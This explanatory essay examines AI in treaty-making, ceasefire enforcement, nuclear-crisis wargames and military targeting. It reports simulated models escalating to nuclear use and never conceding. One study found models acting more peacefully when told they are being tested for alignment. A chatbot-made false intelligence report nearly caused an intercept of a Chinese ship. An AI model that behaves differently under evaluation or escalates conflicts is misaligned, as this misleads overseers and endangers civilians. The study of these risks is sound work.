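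The article refers to a "person", so software can't hold full powers. But states could change this rule, and a foreign minister can already sign a text written entirely by a machine.

Letting software sign within limits would be more awkward, because a secret limit might not protect the government that set it. Under Article 47, a state can't escape a treaty because its representative ignored a specific restriction, unless it told the other states about the restriction beforehand. Suppose the same rule covered software, and a government secretly instructed its program never to give up a certain port. If the program gave up the port anyway, the treaty would still bind the government. Announcing the limit in advance would avoid this but reveal the government's bottom line. Human envoys work under the same rule, but they can check with their government when a clause worries them, and they risk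 their careers if they don't.

Ratification gives a government a chance to reconsider a treaty after it has been negotiated. By ratifying, a state confirms to the others that it consents to be bound, and many constitutions require the legislature to agree first. President Wilson had full authority to negotiate the Treaty of Versailles, which he did in person, and he signed it in 1919. The US Senate nevertheless rejected it for the last time in March 1920, when it fell seven votes short of the required two-thirds majority.

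Winning the votes to approve a treaty takes a politician with followers. CSIS cites research showing that domestic factions protect their own interests in any international agreement, and that groups opposed to peace may try to wreck it. In 1978 Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, agreed at Camp David to return the Sinai to Egypt, and the Israeli parliament approved by 84 votes to 19. Begin was a lifelong nationalist, and a more dovish prime minister who offered the same land would probably have faced him as leader of the opposition. Software could have proposed the same terms, but it would have lacked supporters and a political record that could reassure doubters.

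A treaty binds the state, and continues to bind it after the signatory dies, so the fact that nobody can punish a machine for breaking a promise does not by itself prevent it from making one. But a signatory's exposure to punishment still matters, because leaders who stake their careers on an agreement give the other side some evidence that they mean to keep it. A program's signature provides no such evidence, though a president's public backing of the program would.

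AI could still help a leader win approval at home for an agreement. In October 2016 Colombian voters rejected a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas by 50.2% to 49.8%, so fewer than three in every thousand voters could have reversed the result by switching sides. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. But opponents could use the same software, and a peace agreement needs support for years after the effect of a conversation has faded.

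### Monitoring and automatic enforcement

The case for using machines is stronger once the treaty is in force. Enemies often fail to make peace because neither can rely on the other to keep its word when circumstances change. A machine that monitored the ceasefire line and imposed penalties without waiting for politicians might make promises easier to believe. In the Michigan Public story, Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security said that AI could help monitor ceasefires and enforce sanctions.

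Suppose a state would gain the equivalent of $500 million by secretly moving artillery into a buffer zone, and would forfeit $1 billion in frozen assets if penalised. Let p be the chance that monitors detect the move and q the chance that the penalty then follows. The expected loss is p × q × $1 billion. With a few patrols and a committee reluctant to impose the penalty, p might be 0.3 and q 0.5, so the expected loss is $150 million, well below the gain. Better sensors that raise p to 0.9 increase the expected loss to $450 million, which is still less than the gain. If the penalty is also automatic, q rises to 1 and the expected loss becomes $900 million, so the state can expect to lose more than it gains by cheating.

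False alarms can remove the incentive to comply. Suppose the software examines 10,000 vehicle movements a day and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. A state that never cheats would then set off about 100 alerts a day. Inspectors could work through that many, so the software would help them greatly. But if every alert triggered the penalty, the honest state would lose its billion dollars on the first day, just as a cheat would, and would have no reason to stay honest. Inspectors can tell the two apart, but governments can pressure inspectors and dispute their findings, so q falls again. A group that wanted the war to resume could also stage violations in front of the cameras.

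The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a violation, but CSIS found its models' drafts vague on the details of monitoring and verification. They would also have to agree on who can switch the machine off. If either government can do so, the machine adds little to that government's promise, and if neither can, nobody can stop a mistake. Money in a third country's bank is the best candidate for automatic penalties, because the bank can release or withhold it without anyone using force.

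Diplomats have already tried automatic enforcement without machines. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them. The trigger worked as intended, but sanctions do little unless governments are willing to freeze accounts and search ships.

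## What do AI models choose when they play national leaders in a crisis?

In a crisis, a national leader has to decide whether to threaten, fight, wait or give way, sometimes within hours. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use. But military and diplomatic staff are starting to use language models, so leaders may still receive advice that came from a model. Researchers have tested what models choose by having them play leaders in simulated crises. The models often escalate, but how far depends heavily on the rules of the game and the wording of the question.

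### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five AI models play the leaders of imaginary countries. The models responded to one another over 14 simulated days by choosing from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiating to starting a war, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All five escalated to some degree. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons. The researchers found no reliable pattern in when the models escalated.

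That experiment had no human players to compare the models with. Max Lamparth, who co-wrote the study, made that comparison the same year with different colleagues. They gave 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the experts' teams. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models in both experiments are now several generations old.

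### A nuclear tournament

Payne, who works at King's College London, ran a longer game with three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, the model first reflected on the situation and on how far it could believe its opponent. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

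| Model | Games reaching "tactical use" or higher | Games reaching a strategic nuclear threat or higher | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the "tactical use" level in 95% of games. Payne describes this as near-universal nuclear use, but the count includes two higher steps on the escalation ladder that are only threats against cities, so the share of games in which a side used a nuclear weapon may be somewhat lower.

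All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that simulated accidents. The rule gave any nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the study, takes its ironic title from these two accidents and one decision. Payne set the accident rate, so the 14% in the table is weak evidence about GPT-5.2's own choices.

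The models behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, Claude won all six of its matches against other models and GPT-5.2 lost all four. When there was a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. The highest level of escalation GPT-5.2 typically reached also rose, from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening cities. In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns while its government faced overthrow, then ordered nuclear strikes on the 19th. Gemini had just forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through.

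These swings are less certain than the percentages make them look. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would still occur by chance about 6% of the time for either model. The two results also overlap because both include the games between Claude and GPT-5.2, in which Claude won all three open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline. The deadline scenarios were also more desperate in other ways, as Payne acknowledges, since two of them threatened the player with destruction. It still seems unwise to assume that a model that is cautious in a slow crisis will be cautious in a fast one.

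Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, starting with a symbolic gesture, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest action the models took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9% of choices. Models that were losing sometimes fought less.

### Rules that punish concessions

Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules of the game made it a bad move to concede to an opponent who wasn't conceding too. After each turn, the side that had acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it had been. A big enough lead in territory won the game outright, and in games with a deadline, the side ahead at the end won. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but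 civilian deaths didn't count towards the result.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. One warned that backing down would make allies defect. The briefing for the scenario in which Gemini chose all-out war told players that the enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that escalates after reading this may be following instructions.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) provides some evidence for this explanation. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected escalation when they put two AI-led nuclear powers into a border crisis. But the AI players, which set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, found ways out of the crisis. They did so again after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson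 then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models are trained on. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts only in private meetings that the training texts don't cover.

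Both explanations could be right, since a model might draw on the writing about coercion only when somebody tells it to win. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't settle the question. If they are right that the goal is what matters, a government could leave "win" out of a model's instructions. That is only partly reassuring, because a government in a real border crisis usually wants to settle the dispute on its own terms and would probably tell the model so.

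### Five answers to the same question

Twenty-one games are too few to separate a model's tendencies from chance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger sample of responses to written scenarios, without the back-and-forth of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country in the leading role and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

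In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The two nuclear options together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's answers, and Claude never chose it. The models were much more restrained than in Payne's study, although Jensen and colleagues tested the same version of GPT. The scenarios differ too much for a direct comparison, but one difference is that the benchmark had no territory to win.

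The models' answers were often inconsistent. When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, with only the order of the options changed, it chose the same option every time on just 43% of prompts. On 24% of escalation prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

Variation between runs matters because a leader in a crisis will usually hear only one answer. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 40% of runs and a conventional threat in the rest. If staff ask once, there is a 40% chance that they will bring the leader a recommendation for a nuclear threat, and the leader has no way of knowing that another run might have been different. An official who wants a nuclear threat can also keep asking until the model recommends one, then truthfully say that the AI recommended it. The chance of getting at least one such recommendation in five runs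 is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

The benchmark ran the models with a good deal of randomness in their answers. Engineers can turn this down, which would make a model repeat its likeliest answer but wouldn't make that answer better. A military staff could instead ask the question a hundred times and report how the answers split. This is more honest, but if a model chooses a threat 40 times out of 100, that doesn't mean the threat has a 40% chance of working. A model can also be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, with all five runs agreeing on 72% of prompts, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

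Human advisers also contradict one another, and some change their minds from one day to the next. The benchmark can't show whether they are more consistent than the models, because no people answered its questions. But a leader who has known an adviser for years can learn something by asking what changed since yesterday, whereas a model's second run retains no information from the first.

### Changing the question

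The models' choices depended heavily on which country was deciding. Across the eight models, the nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. For example, a quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

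Differences in which country's civilians a model protects are harder to defend. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which an enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 of the player's civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian, 13 when they were French and none when they were American. Opus 5.5, a larger model from the same family, didn't show this pattern. A government that uses a foreign model could therefore get advice that depends on who its enemy is, and testing another model from the same family might not reveal this.

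The description of a dispute and the language a model reasons in can also change what it chooses. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played out a crisis over American pressure to acquire Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt stressed possible American coercion. When it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, escalation fell back nearly to its usual level. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Several of the nine had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all of them took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

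*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports that models answer differently when told they are being tested, which is a problem for anyone testing them. Chupilkin asked 20 recent models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a full-scale war. The average was 20.7. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut it to 7.3, and every model's score fell. The chance of winning had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, but civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 once it was included. This was mainly because the chance of winning mattered less, as the models did not consistently give more weight to civilian casualties.

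Chupilkin's result suggests that models may act more peacefully in a test than in use, so a ministry that announces it is testing for safety may see a more peaceful adviser than the one it will get. The usual objection to wargames is that they err in the other direction, because players are reckless when nothing real is at stake.

### Comparisons with people

People in wargames know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson note that games also push them towards action. A fair test therefore requires people and models to play the same game. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues had six models and groups of American business students play countries or organisations in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and the Arctic. Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first.

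The models matched the students' exact choices 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched about 17–33% of the time, and the models did no better than that in the second round. However, the published prompt requested both rounds' choices at once, whereas the students made their second choices after discussing the results of the first. The students therefore had information that the models apparently lacked, which could explain much of the drop.

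Matching students is a strange standard for advice to a president. The simulation had no correct answers, so a model's disagreement with the students could not show whether its judgement was better or worse than theirs. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from an institute at George Mason University, describes a game with a clearer purpose, in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-run Russia over a simulated day of crisis. The attachés and other specialists judged how plausibly Russian its behaviour was. An army can train against a convincing imitation of an opponent without taking advice from it.

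### Cuba and Petrov

Human leaders have faced a few real nuclear crises. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured bombing them, and the military chiefs went on arguing for an attack. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American plane over Cuba, killing its pilot, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

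Both leaders in the Cuban crisis gave something up, which no model did in Payne's tournament. But Payne's players had no private channel, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice format left out private signals and conditional offers. Neither test let a model make the kind of private offer that helped end the Cuban crisis, so we don't know whether a model would have thought of it.

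The Cuban missile crisis is mixed evidence for human judgement. Khrushchev started it by sending the missiles. Fidel Castro urged him to strike the United States with nuclear weapons if it invaded Cuba. Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons that Washington didn't know about, so the invasion that some of Kennedy's advisers wanted could have led to nuclear war.

The other famous case is a false warning. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning centre south of Moscow when the computers reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Ground radars later showed no missiles, and investigators concluded that sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warnings.

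Petrov had no power to launch anything, although people often say he refused to start a nuclear war. His job was to report, and Soviet leaders would have decided what to do, probably after seeing radar data. Nobody knows how they would have responded if he had reported a real attack, but an early false confirmation would clearly have been dangerous in such a tense month. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly involve only five missiles and that the warning system was new and hard to trust, but he also described his decision as partly a guess.

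Some of this reasoning is simple enough to automate. If the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and the system produced a false alarm like this on one night in 1,000, then an alarm was about a hundred times as likely to be false as real. The harder part was doubting the satellites, which is the kind of guess at a hidden explanation that Hunter and Bowen think machines can't make. A current model might well make it. But testing a model on Petrov's evening would prove little, because the story is widely told online. League and Dawson ran into this problem with Napoleon. In their games, the AI-led France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before.

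### Testing an adviser

These experiments are most useful for identifying models that governments shouldn't rely on. If a model recommends nuclear threats in one run and restraint in the next, or protects civilians according to nationality, a government has good reason not to consult it in a crisis. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) recommends using wargames as stress tests, which can expose failures but can't prove that a model is safe. Even a model that never chose nuclear use in 300 independent trials could choose it about once in a hundred, and a real crisis won't be a random draw from the test scenarios. Each new version of a model would also need its own tests.

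Human leaders would fail the same standard. If historians count ten serious nuclear crises since 1945, all of which ended without nuclear use, that record is statistically compatible with a true risk as high as 26% per crisis. Payne similarly argues that the taboo on nuclear weapons may appear strong partly because of luck. So the evidence doesn't establish that people choose better than current models in a nuclear crisis, and it falls far short of establishing that models choose better. The case for leaving the decision to a president has to rest largely on other grounds, such as who has the authority to risk a country's survival and who must answer for it.

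## When a human has the final say, who is really deciding?

A government can reserve a decision for a person without giving that person a real chance to make it. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This concern also applies to presidents, but most of the evidence comes from lower levels, where analysts write reports and officers approve targets.

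### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose an officer approves strike targets that software recommends. Each target appears on a screen with a photograph, coordinates, a label such as "missile store" and a confidence score such as 94%. The officer can reject any of them.

If software sends an officer a new target every minute, the officer has time to read the label, such as "missile store", but not to question it. The officer never sees the thousands of other sites the software has already discarded. The score beside the label looks precise, but it may measure only how closely the building resembles other missile stores, and it doesn't show that the photograph of the building is seven years old. To check the label, the officer needs a source the software didn't use. The photograph may not be one, because it and the label may both come from the same database entry.

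Approving a target when in doubt is also safer for the officer's career, because it is easier to blame the software for a bad target than to explain having rejected a real one.

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. People can show it by acting on wrong advice or by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed, is called "algorithm aversion".

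Better software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research, which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a system is wrong about 10% of targets and its reviewer catches 60% of the errors, so the reviewer misses errors on 4% of all targets. After an upgrade, the system is wrong about only 2% of targets, but the reviewer sees errors so rarely that they catch just 10% of them. Missed errors fall to 1.8% of targets, so the army was right to install the upgrade, but the reviewer now stops only two errors per thousand targets, down from 60.

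### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to such advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.

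Participants then had either 10 or 7 seconds to assess each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Recommendations were correct or incorrect at random.

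People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice. Those who knew a little followed it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. An officer given a short briefing on AI could therefore be more likely to trust it too readily than one given no briefing.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results cover the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

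| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all trials analysed, including the roughly half in which the AI was right. The last row covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, so it better measures how often bad advice misleads people.

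Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, but this looks doubtful. They say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, yet their analysis seems to include nearly all the trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. With 236 cadets, five easy aircraft each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, the experiment should have produced about 524 easy trials with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

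The finding that cadets followed bad advice less often than the public is stronger. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. This adjustment was important because cadets got 77% correct in practice while the public got 52%, little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it hadn't (4.6%). For the public, the two rates were almost equal.

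West Point's training may explain this, but so may the way the academy selects its students, or the public's three years of exposure to AI between the two surveys. The experiment was also easier than real work in one respect, because participants could check the AI's answer against the wings and tail in the picture. An officer looking at an old database entry often has nothing to check it against.

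### The Vincennes

People can also kill by ignoring a machine that is right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from a nearby airport and flew towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues write that the cruiser's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification.

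The US Navy's investigation supports a slightly weaker version. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a military one. The captain, who had less than four minutes to decide, believed them and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit, and the display made this easier. It showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing, so someone had to compare successive readings during a gun battle. An order to trust the machine might have saved Flight 655, but the same order contributed to the loss of the British Tornado over Kuwait in 2003, when Patriot's software misidentified the aircraft.

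### A thousand targets in a day

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources and helps staff find targets and plan strikes. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff plan by clicking and dragging in a single program, which also draws on language models such as Anthropic's Claude. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven helped identify the top-priority targets and choose weapons for them.

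American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, quoted by Breaking Defense, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days.

One person approving 1,000 targets in a day without sleeping would have about 86 seconds per target. Ten people sharing the work would have over 14 minutes per target. At the campaign's average of 342 targets a day, a single approver would have about four minutes per target.

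These sums don't show how long anybody looked at a target. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the first day's strikes drew on a long-standing target list, so staff had done much of the work months or years earlier. That makes the 86 seconds less alarming, but it means the final approval depended on the quality of old files.

Rudaw repeats a claim by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, that targeting 1,000 sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whereas one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. By those figures, the human work per site fell from between 6 and 13 working days to about five minutes. Sankar's company sells the software, but if his figures are even roughly right, either the machine now does nearly all the work of examining a site or that work is no longer done.

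Maven's accuracy is unclear. Air Force Times cites a 2024 report in which the system was right about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures are too old to be much use in judging the version used in Iran. Officials have confirmed that Maven helped plan the strikes, but they haven't said how many of the first 1,000 targets it proposed and how many it only sorted from the existing list.

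An officer approving one target can't ask whether the whole campaign makes sense. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that forces mainly use AI systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

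### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the death toll at 120 children, while the Arms Control Association puts it at more than 170 people, mostly pupils. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile.

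The building was once inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base, and the school later had its own website, but American intelligence files still classified it as a military facility. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note went unseen, partly because the military's computer systems didn't exchange data.

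The Washington Post (2026) and Reuters (2026) reported within two weeks that the strike was probably American and that outdated intelligence may have caused it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* explains that when a target file from the Defense Intelligence Agency is old, intelligence officers should check it against data from the agency that handles satellite images. They apparently didn't do this adequately in the rush of the war's first phase.

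Semafor reports that people, not AI, were to blame. It also notes that reviewers with outdated information and no older photographs for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the target. Giving an approver an hour instead of 86 seconds would probably have changed nothing unless they used it to look for information outside the file.

The public record doesn't show whether Maven selected or ranked the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon about this in March. Associated Press (2026) reported that by early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the investigator submitted a first version of the findings in April and that Central Command, which runs American operations in the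 Middle East, has held on to it. The strongest criticism of the software that the evidence supports is that it helped people act faster on a bad file without alerting them that the file was bad.

The military has responded by using more AI. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that Palantir changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World) says that Central Command also tightened its procedures.

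A second review by machine seems a sensible fix, because a machine can compare thousands of files with recent photographs, which people evidently hadn't done. Its value depends on the data it uses. Suppose 10 of 1,000 files are out of date. A review that uses new satellite images might catch eight of them, but one that uses only the same database would catch none and would make the approver more confident in all ten.

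### The false report about a Chinese ship

AI's part is clearer in an incident from the spring of 2026, although the account depends on anonymous sources. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the Iran war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

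*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

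Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One of CNN's four sources said the episode "almost started a war". CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not comment.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A report in the standard format used to be modest evidence that somebody had spent hours weighing the sources. It no longer is, because a chatbot can produce the format in seconds, but readers had no reason to read such reports differently. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always hidden uncertainty, but AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

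The case also supports keeping people involved, because people did stop the operation. Going back to the original intelligence revealed the error, which another approval of the finished report would not have done. According to Schuler, the military has no single standard for verifying information that AI produces, so whether anyone goes back to the original depends on the unit.

### Lavender

The best-known dispute about human approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to Hamas or another armed group. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six intelligence officers, reported that early in the war Lavender had listed up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers reportedly often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew from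 a sample that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in 206 hours, and about 3,700 of the names would be wrong. Checking that a target is male would remove almost none of those errors, because men identified by mistake would pass the check.

The Israeli military denied that Lavender produced a list of people to attack. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, call the claim that officers had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

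The two accounts differ on whose decision it was. If +972 is right, junior officers were supposed to decide and mostly didn't. If Kahn and colleagues are right, senior commanders decided in advance how many mistakes they would tolerate, and a careful officer applying their rule would still have approved many of the wrong people. A 20-second check would be a serious failure in the first case, but extending it to 20 minutes might not have saved many lives in the second. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of how long officers spent on each check and how often they refused approval.

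### Do people improve on the machine?

On average, people and machines together don't decide better than either would alone, which weakens one argument for human approval. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT, combined the results of 106 experiments. People and machines together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, as an approving officer does.

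Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was better to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. This suggests that people need to be good at a task themselves to tell whether the AI has got it right.

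Newer work with stronger models suggests that better collaboration reduces the loss. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues gave 70 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those using ordinary reference tools scored 75%. Those using a language model that compared its diagnosis with theirs and pointed out disagreements scored 82–85%. The model alone scored 90%, though its lead over the doctors who used it wasn't statistically significant. There was no sign that adding a doctor improved on the model's score.

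The more accurate targeting software is, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on its recommendations. Suppose a share m of the recommended targets are right, and the reviewer blocks a share c of the wrong ones and a share a of the right ones. If approving a wrong target is as bad as blocking a right one, the reviewer helps only when (1 − m) × c is greater than m × a. When the software is right 90% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to block a wrong target as a right one, and when it is right 99% of the time, more than 99 times as likely.

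In war, the two mistakes rarely matter equally. If bombing a school is 50 times as bad as leaving a missile store alone for another day, a reviewer of the 99% accurate system needs to be only about twice as likely to block a wrong target as a right one. An army can therefore have good reason to keep a reviewer who lowers the system's accuracy. But this reasoning applies only to a reviewer who can tell right from wrong targets at least a little, because one who blocks targets at random or approves everything only adds delay.

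### Skills that fade

Reviewers learn to spot errors by doing the work themselves. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that this ability would fade in people who only watch a machine, and later studies partly support this prediction. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away some of the automation. The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft were mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

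A more recent example comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied specialists with thousands of procedures behind them, in four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Within months of its introduction, the rate in colonoscopies done without it had fallen to 22.4%. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

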